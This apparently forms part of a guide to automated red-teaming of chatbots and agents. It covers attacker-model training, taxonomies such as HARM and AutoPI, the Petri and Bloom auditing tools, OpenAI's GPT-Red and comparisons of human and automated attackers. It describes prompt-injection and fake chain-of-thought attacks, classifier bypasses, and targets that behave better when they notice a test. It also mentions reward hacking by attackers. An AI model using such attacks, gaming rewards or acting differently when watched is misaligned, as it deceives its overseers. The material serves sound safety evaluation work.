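A thousand more successful attacks in the same three cells would not change this number. If the pharmacy counted every cell with an attack, successful or not, the number would be 4 out of 6, or 67%.

Coverage of the grid doesn't measure failures that its axes leave out. This grid has no column for language, so the search could reach 100% coverage without trying the mixed-language questions that the pharmacy's chatbot gets wrong. If a rewrite happened to mix languages, the search would file it under an existing style and might discard it for a higher-scoring attack in a single language. The fixed list of strategies in *CoFiBreak* has the same limitation, since it can't include new strategies that appear during the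 search.

Failures can also disappear within a cell, because each cell has room for only one attack. The attack that the pharmacy discarded in step 4 might have produced a dose that was too high, while the one it kept produced the name of the wrong medicine. These are separate problems to fix. The pharmacy could avoid losing either by saving every successful attack in a separate log.

Clustering the failures from a broad search with no grid can suggest new rows or columns for someone designing one. After their zero-shot search, Perez and colleagues used a program to sort the questions that caused failures into 100 clusters by similarity. Questions in one cluster asked what the chatbot would do if its actions had no consequences, and those in another asked about embarrassing or memorable moments in its life.

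## Aiming an attacker model at a chosen domain

Automated search can focus on a single domain. Suppose a shoe shop's chatbot answers questions about returns. Customers have 30 days to return unworn shoes for a refund, but sale items earn only store credit. For now, the shop only wants to know how often the chatbot gets this policy wrong. An attacker model can write the tests, and a person can aim the model in five main ways.

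| Control | What the shop could supply | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A sentence describing wrong refund advice | What the attacker tries to cause | A model expands the goal into something else |
| Seeds | Past complaints about refunds | Where each attack starts | The attacks stay close to the seeds, or a vague seed leads to an implausible story |
| Taxonomy | A list of product types, purchase types and excuses | How the tests spread over the domain | The search skips whatever the list omits |
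| Judge or reward | The refund rules and a scoring guide | Which replies count as failures, and what a trained attacker learns | The judge lacks the knowledge to score correctly, or the attacker exploits its mistakes |
| Environment | The chatbot's real instructions and order records | What the target sees and can do | The target notices that it is in a test |

Most systems use several of these controls together. Rainbow Teaming's grid, for example, is a small taxonomy that sorts attacks as the search finds them.

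### A goal in plain language

Many attacker models learn from a general safety classifier, which rewards them for drawing out any harmful reply. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that such an attacker may end up provoking only profanity, even if the classifier recognizes many other problems. In April 2026 they described a way to train a single attacker that accepts whatever goal a person types in.

A large language model first reads the goal and writes specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request, and a *rubric*, which is a scoring guide for deciding whether a reply achieved the goal. For the shoe shop, an example might be a customer who wants cash back for sale boots, and a disguise might be a story about a manager's promise. A program combines one example with one disguise to make an instruction, and the attacker writes an attack from it. The target replies, and a judge applies the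 rubric to the reply, so nobody has to build a detector for refund errors beforehand. The attacker scores 1 for a success, 0 for a usable attack that fails, and −0.2 for output with no usable attack.

The attacker had 8 billion parameters and trained on 36,220 of these instructions. Its success rate was 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 34% for the same model without this training. On goals left out of training, the rates were 29% and 21%. A version trained against a different target reached 38% on those left-out goals.

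The 85% and the 29% are not directly comparable. A language model with a rubric judged the familiar goals, while programs from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, judged the new ones, mostly by searching replies for telltale patterns. The gains of 51 points on familiar goals and 8 to 17 points on new ones are more informative. Success on some new goals also peaked partway through training, so further practice on the training goals probably made the attacker more specialized.

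On some of the new goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero. The model that expanded those goals had changed their details, so the detector was looking for something different from what the attacker pursued. The shop's goal of "wrong refund advice" could likewise turn into "advice on refund fraud." The shop would then see no failures and might conclude that its chatbot was reliable. An employee could catch the mistake by reading a few of the generated examples before starting the search.

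An attacker model that refuses to write attacks can also make a target look safe, unless someone counts the refusals separately. The attacker often refuses when asked to write requests for malware, but is unlikely to refuse when asked to write questions about refunds. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started with a model that had ordinary safety training and still turned it into an effective attacker. Their reward helps discourage refusals, because a refusal normally contains no usable attack and so gets the lowest score.

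### Spreading the tests over a taxonomy

A goal specifies what the attacker should cause but doesn't make it cover the whole domain. An early remedy was to generate tests from the top down, starting with a taxonomy of risks. HARM, the system presented in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), divides eight broad risks into 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 descriptors. The team took the branch on bias from an earlier project. GPT-4 wrote the other branches by analogy, and the researchers refined its lists. In a taxonomy for the shoe shop, an axis might be the type of purchase, a bucket might be discounted goods and a descriptor might be clearance boots.

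HARM's program picks several descriptors at a time, favoring those with few questions so far. It puts them in a prompt with examples that people wrote, and GPT-3.5 writes new questions. The questions come in six styles: direct, implied, realistic story, role-play, false premise, and dilemma. This produced about 128,000 questions, or roughly 57 per descriptor.

Zhang and colleagues put 24,250 of the questions to six small open models, all now obsolete, and had GPT-3.5 rate the safety of the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat was the safest overall, scoring 87 out of 100 to Zephyr-7B-beta's 76. But Zephyr scored higher on misinformation (84 to 79) and very slightly higher on professional guidance, such as medical and legal advice. A developer who compared only the overall scores could have chosen the less safe model for either of those domains.

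The questions could also start longer conversations. To teach an attacker to follow up after the first reply, the team trained it on the human side of Anthropic's 38,961 crowdworker conversations. Over five rounds, the safety scores of four of the six models fell steadily. A fixed opening question keeps the attacker near its assigned subject. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes mode collapse less likely than when an attacker invents every question itself.

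A taxonomy, like Rainbow Teaming's grid, can't direct the search to anything it leaves out. GPT-4 was good at listing concepts similar to those already in the taxonomy, which fills out existing branches but may not add missing ones.

A taxonomy can also list methods of attack. AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis published in November 2026, tests agents for prompt injection using a taxonomy of 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each class covers one way to mislead a model, such as disguising where a piece of text came from. For every scenario, an attacker model, which needs no training, writes one injection per sub-technique, then uses a judge's comments to rework the ones that fail.

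On AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for agents that use tools, AutoPI succeeded against the open model Qwen3.6-35B with more than 90% of the techniques, while no other attacker exceeded 65%. AutoPI also broke more than 70% of the scenarios. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant target, its success rate was 20% to 50% higher than those of three recent attackers, and it succeeded with 25% to 400% more classes. The last range makes the difference seem larger than it is, because there are only six classes and going from one to five is a 400% increase.

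AutoPI has access to both the user's task and the attacker's goal in each scenario, which is an unrealistic advantage because real attackers seldom know the task. It also uses only one sub-technique at a time, although real injections usually combine several.

A person can start AutoPI from a ready-made injection, or seed, instead of the full list. With a strong seed, it needed fewer attempts to succeed but used fewer techniques. A weak seed gave worse results on both measures. The shop's equivalent would be to start every test from the one complaint that had already embarrassed it. This would be quick but would mostly reproduce that complaint.

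Restricting an attacker to one technique can still reveal weaknesses that a broader search misses. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. The model withstood the attacker in 36% of scenarios when the attacker could use only a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not explore it thoroughly.

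### Learning which seeds work together

A team with thousands of seeds can't try every combination. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One trained a small network to choose which combinations to try, without changing the attacker model. They used a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 disguises. Combining one request with two disguises already gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picked from the same collection at random.

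Each trial starts with 500 random combinations. For each one, the network estimates an average reward μ and an uncertainty σ, then draws a score at random:

**score ~ Normal(μ, σ²)**

The combination with the highest score becomes the attacker's instruction. The attacker writes the attack, the target replies, a judge rates the exchange, and the network updates its estimates. Because scores are drawn at random, an uncertain combination can be chosen even if its μ is lower. Suppose one combination has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, while a less familiar one has μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.3. The second gets the higher score about 26% of the time. If both σ values were a tenth as large, it would almost never do so.

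Because the network works with embeddings, it can apply what it learns from one combination to others with similar meanings. It needs to generalize this way because the system never reuses a successful combination. The team ran 10,000 trials against each of three open models from before 2025, with one setting that favored exploration and one that favored known successes.

| Target | Random choice | Learned choice, more exploration | Learned choice, less exploration |
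|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

The learned choice helped most against Llama 3 70B, where random combinations seldom worked. Zymet and colleagues also report that it produced more diverse successes than random choice did, but one of their measures counts the different requests used, which favors the method with more successes.

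An attacker can still drift from its instruction, and a judge that only checks whether a reply is harmful would reward it anyway. The system therefore uses a classifier to check whether each attack is on topic. If one isn't, the system discards it and tries again with a new combination. The shoe shop could aim the whole search by replacing the public collection with its own refund questions and customers' excuses, and the same check would catch attacks about delivery times.

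### From a refund policy to scored conversations

Anthropic has released two open-source tools that let a person aim an attacker by describing a situation or a behavior. Petri, released in October 2025, explores many behaviors, while Bloom, released that December, measures one behavior in depth. A developer might use Petri to discover that a chatbot sometimes invents refund rules, then use Bloom to find out how often. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations, and integrated Bloom with Petri.

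Petri starts from a seed, usually a paragraph describing a situation. The attacker model, which Petri calls the auditor, invents a user from the seed, writes the target's background instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with the target. If the target resists, the attacker can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring scales, and people running it can add their own. They can also give the attacker reference material, such as a shop's returns handbook.

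Bloom writes the scenarios itself. The current version, as Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains, would take the shoe shop through these steps:

1. **Description.** An employee defines wrong refund advice as any statement about returns that contradicts the shop's policy, and lists ways it could happen. The employee also sets the limits: an offer to check with a colleague is not an error. Two to five example conversations help.
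2. **Analysis.** A model writes a detailed account of the behavior and analyzes the examples. The employee can correct this text before continuing.
3. **Scenarios.** A model writes 20 situations, such as a customer who bought sale boots 25 days ago and wants cash. The employee also requests two variations of each. In one the customer is upset, and in the other the customer insists that a manager approved the refund. This gives 20 + 2 × 20 = 60 tests.
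4. **Rubric.** A model writes a scale from 1 to 10 on which higher scores mean clearer signs of the behavior. The employee can edit the rubric and delete unrealistic scenarios.
5. **Conversations.** An attacker model plays each customer for up to 15 turns. If the chatbot can look up orders, the attacker also makes up what the lookup returns.
6. **Scores.** A judge model rates each transcript for wrong refund advice. It also rates how realistic the scenario was and whether the target seemed to know it was in a test.

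The employee has to give the real refund policy to both the target chatbot and the judge. By default, a model writes the target's background instructions, so the chatbot in the tests might follow an invented policy with a 60-day limit. Bloom has a setting that places fixed text, which the attacker can't change, at the start of those instructions. Without the policy, the judge would have to guess what the right answer was.

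Suppose nine of the 60 conversations score 7 or more, the threshold that Bloom's developers used. In their terms, the *elicitation rate* is

**conversations scoring at least 7 / all conversations = 9 / 60 = 15%**

The share of customers who get wrong advice may differ from the 15% found in the tests, because a model decided how often the tests would mention sale items. The nine failures could also be three versions of each of three scenarios about sale boots, in which case the shop may have only one problem to fix.

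The choice of models affects the scenarios and the conversations too. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had different models write questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned Democratic. In another test, the target had hidden instructions to become more and more peppy as a conversation went on. With most attacker models, the target's average score was about 6 points higher than a normal model's, but with GPT-5 the difference was only about 1 point. The shop should therefore keep all its settings fixed if it wants to compare this month's chatbot with last month's.

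Automatically written tests can also have the wrong expected answer. *AdaT²* infers the rules in an agent's policy from the agent's replies and looks for tests on both sides of each rule, such as a return on day 30 and one on day 31. A language model with access to the policy judged 74% to 88% of the resulting tests valid, depending on the domain. The tests caught four of the eight faults that the researchers had planted in the retail domain, which is the closest to the shoe shop, and all eight in the airline domain. The shop doesn't have to infer its own policy, but an employee should still check the expected answers.

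### How well the scores agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used the *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

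Forty transcripts is a small sample. If they were selected at random, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The developers had also adjusted the judge's instructions in response to mistakes by these two models, which may have given those models an advantage. They made the comparison with the original version of Bloom, so a newer judge with a newly generated rubric might do better or worse.

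A judge can rank transcripts correctly and still give an inaccurate failure rate. If it scored every transcript two points too high, its scores could correlate almost perfectly with the human labels while many harmless conversations crossed the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most often at the two ends of the scale. The few large disagreements mostly involved borderline behavior or transcripts full of technical language.

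They also tested the whole system by giving models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users. Bloom's scores clearly separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of ten such quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the normal model promoted itself about as much. This shows that Bloom can detect behavior as strong as a deliberately planted quirk, but an occasional error, such as a chatbot sometimes misstating one refund rule, is harder to detect.

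Scores can also change from run to run. When the team repeated each scenario five times, scenarios with middling average scores varied the most, because small differences in the conversation could raise or lower the score. Even when the transcript stayed the same, some judges' scores varied. Over five gradings of the same transcript, Claude judges almost always repeated their scores, while GPT-5's varied much more. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, since one that misinterprets the refund policy can make the same mistake every time.

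Few general-purpose judges have specialist knowledge. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human judges for their new goals, but noted that it takes expertise to decide whether, for example, a piece of code is really harmful. Their pattern-matching detectors were accurate about the patterns they looked for, but a target could do the same harm without matching any of them. At the shoe shop, the specialist is whoever handles returns, and that person could label a few dozen transcripts, including some that the judge passed, without seeing the judge's scores. The shop could then correct the rubric before running hundreds more tests.

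A flawed judge does more damage when the attacker learns from it. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on a single goal and used a garak detector as the reward. The attacks became simpler, and the attacker more often triggered the detector without achieving the goal, known as *reward hacking*. They saw little of this when they trained on many goals with varied rubrics. Attackers tended to learn better when the target model judged its own replies than when a separate small model did.

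### Making the test look like a real shop

Many capable models recognize tests and behave better during them, so an unrealistic scenario can make a target look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of clue that a scenario is a test. Some come from the task itself, such as unusual access to private data, and removing them would change what the test measures. Others come from careless details, such as a customer who talks like a lawyer or an order whose date changes halfway through a conversation.

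To remove the second kind, Anthropic revised its seeds, because the attacker had been filling gaps in vague ones with unlikely details. It also added a classifier that checks each message from the attacker and requests a rewrite if the message is implausible. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced how often the target mentioned being in a test by 22%, the classifier by 37%, and the two together by 47%. These are median relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned it in 20% of conversations would still do so in about 10%. The figures also exclude any cases where a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

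To make scenarios more natural, Anthropic had placed the opportunities for bad behavior later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed the opportunity, so the better score did not necessarily mean the models were safer. In the shop's tests, a customer might mention the sale on the boots so casually that it is easy to miss. The refund question would then test careful reading, which may be fair but is different from the original test.

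Giving the attacker real material from the product also makes its tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's attacker real background instructions, tool definitions and code. The *realism win rate*, a score for how hard the tests were to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the targets cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly, so a less realistic test does not always give a different result, at least for this kind of cheating.

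Petri's add-on Dish goes further by running the target inside the real software it is deployed in. Meridian Labs explains that the target then gets its actual instructions and tools, and the attacker interacts with it as a human user would. The shoe shop could do something similar by connecting a copy of its chatbot to a database of fictional orders. The purchase dates would then stay the same throughout a conversation, and the shop could automatically check whether the chatbot had issued a refund it shouldn't have.

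## People and attacker models tested on the same targets

An attacker model's high success rate may only mean that its target was weak. To find out whether the model is better than people, a developer has to test both on the same target. In three recent comparisons of this kind, the automated side came out ahead each time. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red had broken far more scenarios than human testers. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied Crucible, a website where people practice attacks, and compared users who automated their attacks with users who typed them. Anthropic tested an automated system against its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who find flaws, and reported the result in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026).

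| | GPT-Red | Crucible | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goals | Contest organizers | The company that runs the site | Anthropic |
| Human side | Contest entrants of mixed experience | Users who chose to work by hand | Outsiders working for rewards |
| Automated side | One attacker model, trained for the job | Users who ran any kind of script or program | One automated system |
| Target | GPT-5.1 working as an agent | Chatbots built on models from 2024 and early 2025 | Three generations of classifiers that block help with biological weapons |
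| Time | People had part of a two-week contest; OpenAI's announcement gives no limit for GPT-Red | Users decided when to stop | Weeks to months for people, 24 to 48 hours for the system |
| What counts | Share of scenarios | Share of user-and-challenge pairs solved | Better result on each question and classifier |
| Automated result | 84% | 69.5% | 23 wins and a tie out of 24 |
| Human result | 13% | 47.6% | No wins |

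### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red learned through *self-play*, meaning OpenAI trained the attacker and its targets at the same time. The targets, which Wallace and colleagues call defenders, were a varied group of language models.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's messages. GPT-Red controls the text of one message and tries to make the assistant forward a private file. GPT-Red earns a reward if the assistant forwards the file, and the assistant earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and still writes the summary. If the assistant were rewarded only for resisting, it would learn little of use, because it could resist every attack by refusing to read email.

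As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues say this pushes it toward stronger and more diverse attacks. In Tava's much smaller experiments, training the target alongside the attacker delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it, which gives some reason for caution. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders in many scenarios, which may help keep its attacks varied. It also used about as much computing power as in some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a basic model into a finished product.

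By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts at what OpenAI calls direct prompt injection. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against an older GPT-5 and just under 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. The 0.05% figure is an average over all attempts in one category, while the 23% figure covers only the strongest attacks.

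Both figures measure how well GPT-5.6 resists the attacker that helped train it. A person with a different style of attack might do better or worse. The only comparison with people in OpenAI's announcement used GPT-5.1, a model from before OpenAI began using GPT-Red's predecessors in training.

### The contest behind the 13%

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of a public contest that the security company Gray Swan had run with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, which had 41 scenarios, 13 target models and $40,000 in prizes. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

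The organizers set every goal. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The entrant writes part of a marketing message in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, the assistant's final reply also had to hide what had happened. A program usually checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

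Entrants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. They could try an attack, watch the agent respond and revise it before submitting it for judging. Real attackers rarely have this much information.

GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, which makes its 84% more impressive. But the human side worked under several disadvantages:

- GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave of the contest, and it received fewer attempts than any other model. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so more attempts would probably have broken more scenarios.
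- The organizers hid the models' names, so entrants could not use what they knew about a particular model. GPT-Red had spent its training watching how GPT models respond to attacks.
- Entrants could divide their time among 13 models and dozens of scenarios however they liked. A scenario might survive because few people had tried it.

Entrants also varied widely in skill and activity. The 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote all 63 attacks in a family that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. With only small changes, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

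The best human attacks were also much stronger than the 3.2% average suggests. Dziemian and colleagues later reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, including GPT-5.1. These attacks had already succeeded once against a hard target, so their success rates are not comparable with those of fresh attempts.

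### What the 13% can and cannot mean

The published contest data show that entrants together broke at least 35% of the scenarios they could have tried on GPT-5.1. This conflicts with the most natural reading of OpenAI's human figure, which is that entrants together broke 13% of the scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from the successful attacks, taking at most nine for any combination of model and scenario. It includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 scenarios because 109 / 9 is a little over 12. The two main waves had 37 scenarios between them, and 13 is 35% of 37.

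The true share may be well above 35%, because entrants seldom produce exactly nine successes in every scenario they break. Claude Opus 4.5 contributed only 44 attacks to the benchmark, also from about 13 scenarios.

OpenAI may have counted success differently. If 13 of 100 people beat a scenario, the success rate per person is 13%, but the group has broken the scenario. OpenAI may also have used only some of the human attacks, or rerun them in its own copy of the contest. Dziemian and colleagues found that an attack often failed on a second try, even against the model it had first beaten. They also ran most models, including GPT-5.1, without letting them reason before answering, so a copy with different settings could give different results.

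GPT-Red is probably better than a typical entrant at this task, since 84% is a very high rate on unfamiliar scenarios. The size of its lead over the whole crowd is much less certain and could be far smaller than the 71 points between 84% and 13%.

### Finding an attack and perfecting it

OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, the "fake chain of thought." A chain of thought is the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem. The attacker plants text that imitates these notes, and the target may accept a false conclusion as its own. According to Wallace and colleagues, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

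People had already used attacks of this kind in Gray Swan's contest. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, one of which has the same name and nearly the same description as OpenAI's. It was the most successful of the 27 but worked in only 4.3% of 13,878 attempts, a figure that covers many models and harder conditions. OpenAI's version may differ in important details, but human testers seem to have had the same basic idea.

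GPT-Red's advantage may lie more in refining attacks. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, called it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work," a remark repeated in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). A person who gets a 4% success rate from a new trick may move on, while an attacker model can try hundreds of variations and keep the best.

GPT-Red showed the same persistence in a test on a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and a simulated copy to practice on, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals OpenAI had set. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. The test shows that GPT-Red's skill extends beyond the contest, but it doesn't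 show how that skill compares with people's, because no people attempted the same goals.

In another test without people, OpenAI gave ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent to GPT-Red and to an ordinary GPT-5.5, a capable general model that was instructed to attack. GPT-Red succeeded in more of the scenarios and used less text, which is evidence that its special training helped.

### Conversations and images

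SiliconANGLE reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several exchanges and has limited ability with injections hidden in images. OpenAI said human testers would continue to cover both. The Next Web adds that people still catch problems GPT-Red misses, although neither article gives a count.

The contest could not have revealed GPT-Red's weakness in conversation. Each entrant planted one piece of text, and the agent had one turn to respond, although it could use several tools during that turn. Attackers could not build trust or follow up on a partial concession. If half the scenarios had been long conversations, GPT-Red's lead might have been smaller.

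*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that people attacking through conversation beat the automated attacks of the time. The result is too old to show how people would compare with a current attacker model trained for conversation, but OpenAI still assigns this kind of attack to people.

### Crucible's users chose their own method

Crucible offers challenges in which a chatbot guards a secret and the user has to extract it. Users can type into a web page or connect a program. Mulla and colleagues analyzed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 of these challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. A digitally signed token confirmed each solution, so the results depend very little on anyone's judgment.

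Mulla and colleagues calculated the 69.5% and 47.6% as shares of user-challenge pairs, counting a pair as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. If a user made 600 failed attempts and then succeeded, the pair counts as one success and no failures. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

Counting a session as successful if any attempt works favors whoever tries more often. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. If every attempt had a 1% chance of working, whether automated or manual, about 8% of manual sessions and 99% of automated ones would include a success. In this example, the program succeeds in more sessions only because it makes more attempts, which is a real advantage if attempts are inexpensive and nobody blocks the account.

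The "automated" category includes simple scripts that work through a list of small variations and people who worked partly by hand, so a language model did not necessarily write the attacks. Of the 347 pairs that involved any automation, 160 were purely automated, with a success rate of 76.9%, and 187 were mixed, with a success rate of 63.1%.

Someone who solves a puzzle quickly by one method has no reason to try the other, so the attempts that mixed human and automated methods probably include more cases in which the first method had failed. Their lower success rate therefore does not show that human involvement makes the program less effective.

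Similar problems affect the main comparison, because users picked their own method. People who can write an attack program may also know more about security, and the effort suggests that they are determined. The manual group includes many casual visitors who gave up after a few tries. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved anything. Some of the 22-point gap therefore probably reflects differences between the people who automated and those who didn't.

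The mix of challenges does not seem to explain the gap, although Mulla and colleagues also raise the possibility that people automate mainly on difficult challenges, where automation helps most. In their published results, the automated success rate was higher than the manual rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. By a rough calculation from those rates, manual users would still have succeeded about 48% of the time if they had faced the same mix of challenges as those who automated. The gap shrinks to about 17 points without the two challenges that had no purely manual successes. Many of the individual rates are unreliable, since only one or two people used automation on some challenges.

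The labels are uncertain too, because Crucible did not record which method people used and Mulla and colleagues had to infer it from the logs. They counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer requests. For less obvious sessions, they used a trained classifier and two language models. One language model flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other flagged 881. Mulla and colleagues admit they probably mislabeled some manual sessions as automated.

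People who succeeded by hand were often faster than automated attacks. The median manual solution took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one took 11.6, almost eight times as long, although the paper gives the factor as 5.2. In one successful manual session, the user turned the request into a guessing game and got the secret on the twelfth attempt. An automated session against a chatbot with a database needed 614 attempts.

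The difference in speed is also partly due to users choosing their own method. They have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in 90 seconds, so the easiest puzzles count toward the manual times. Crucible would have to assign each user a method at random to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the user and the puzzle.

Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible and supplies users with sample code for automating attacks, so their employer benefits when automated red teaming looks effective. They disclosed most of the weaknesses described here and published enough detail for readers to check the effect of the challenge mix, but they summarized their results more confidently than those details justify.

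### Anthropic's system against its bug bounty

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for getting past its classifiers that would match or exceed everything the hundreds of participants in its bounty program could find together. It had moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027, and it announced success in October 2026. The goal now appears on an archive page, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

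The comparison used bounties that Anthropic ran between April 20 and September 11. Participants tried to obtain answers to eight questions by getting past classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build biological weapons. Anthropic ran its automated system on the same questions against each of three generations of the classifiers, for 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one.

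This standard is demanding because the automated system had to match the best person on every question, rather than an average that included beginners and people who gave up early. The system also attacked safeguards in current use, whereas GPT-Red's contest used an older model.

The 24 comparisons provide less evidence than 24 unrelated tests would, because the same eight questions appear three times and an attack that gets past one generation of a classifier may need only small changes to get past the next. Luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the system and the best participant had been evenly matched, the system would have had a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all eight questions.

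Unequal conditions are a more serious concern. Anthropic's October update does not explain who decided which of two successful attacks was better, how they decided, or how many attempts the system made. Employees may also have given the system information about the classifiers that outsiders lacked. Anthropic developed the system while the bounty was running or just after it ended, so the developers could have learned from the human submissions. If they did, the result would show that a program can improve on people's attacks, which is useful but different from finding attacks independently. Anthropic has promised a fuller account.

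The times are also hard to compare. Anthropic contrasts 24 to 48 hours for its system with weeks to months for the bounty, but these figures measure calendar time rather than the amount of work. A bounty can stay open for two months while each participant works on it for a few evenings, and the system may have run many copies at once. Calendar time still matters to a company that needs to test a new classifier before next week's release.

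Anthropic judged a comparison that included its own system. The criterion, which it had published beforehand, was loose: whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's. The February goal also covered chemical weapons, while the reported results cover only biological ones. The system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other, which is strong evidence that it is very good at this task, but outsiders can't yet tell how much of its lead came from better access or more attempts.

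### Equal conditions

A fair comparison between people and attacker models requires the same target, the same settings and the same definition of success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of prompt injection, used different definitions of success for the two groups. It counted a human attack only if the agent also completed the user's original task, but did not require this of automated attacks.

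The two sides also need comparable resources, but it is not obvious what counts as comparable. An equal number of attempts would favor a person who thinks for ten minutes before each one over a program designed to make thousands, while equal time would favor the program. Equal spending is probably the most useful basis for a developer deciding what to pay for, but none of the three comparisons includes each side's costs.

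The answer would also depend on how the developer counts the cost of training the attacker model. GPT-Red was very expensive to train, but OpenAI can now use it on every new model. A small company testing one chatbot could not justify that expense. It might hire a skilled tester for a week, perhaps with a tool like Redwood's to speed up the work, or run an attacker model that someone else has trained.

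### Goals fixed in advance

In all three comparisons, the organizers had already chosen where to look. Gray Swan's entrants knew which action they had to make the agent take, Crucible's users knew that the chatbot had a secret, and Anthropic's participants had eight questions to get the model to answer. People could choose which scenario or puzzle to work on, but nobody earned anything for noticing a problem the organizers had not thought of.

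The results therefore measure how well people and programs write attacks once they have a goal. This is a large part of security testing, where the harm is often obvious but hard to cause. It is a smaller part of testing a pharmacy's chatbot, where the most important discovery might be that customers who mix two languages get wrong answers, a problem that is easy to write tests for once someone suspects it.

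Fixed goals make thousands of attempts easy to score, because a program can check whether an agent sent a file or revealed a secret. An unexpected problem needs a judge who can recognize it. A contest about stealing data, for example, would have given no credit to the outside testers who noticed GPT-4o imitating a user's voice.

The 2022 comparison of questions generated by Gopher with questions written by people came closer to testing the choice of subject, because neither side was limited to a narrow topic. However, its judge detected only offensive replies.

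A direct comparison would give human testers and an attacker model access to a pharmacy's chatbot, a general description of its purpose and the same budget. Pharmacists would then judge the reported failures without knowing who had found them, and count the distinct problems, weighting each by the harm it could do. Fifty wrong doses with the same cause would count once. This scoring would reward a person for following up an unusual suspicion and an attacker model for trying subjects that no person had considered.

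Such a test would still have no complete list of failures to score against. The organizers could plant some faults, as *AdaT²* did in its agents, but somebody has already thought of any fault that is planted. They could also wait a few months and see which customer-reported problems both sides had missed.

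## Dividing the work between people and attacker models

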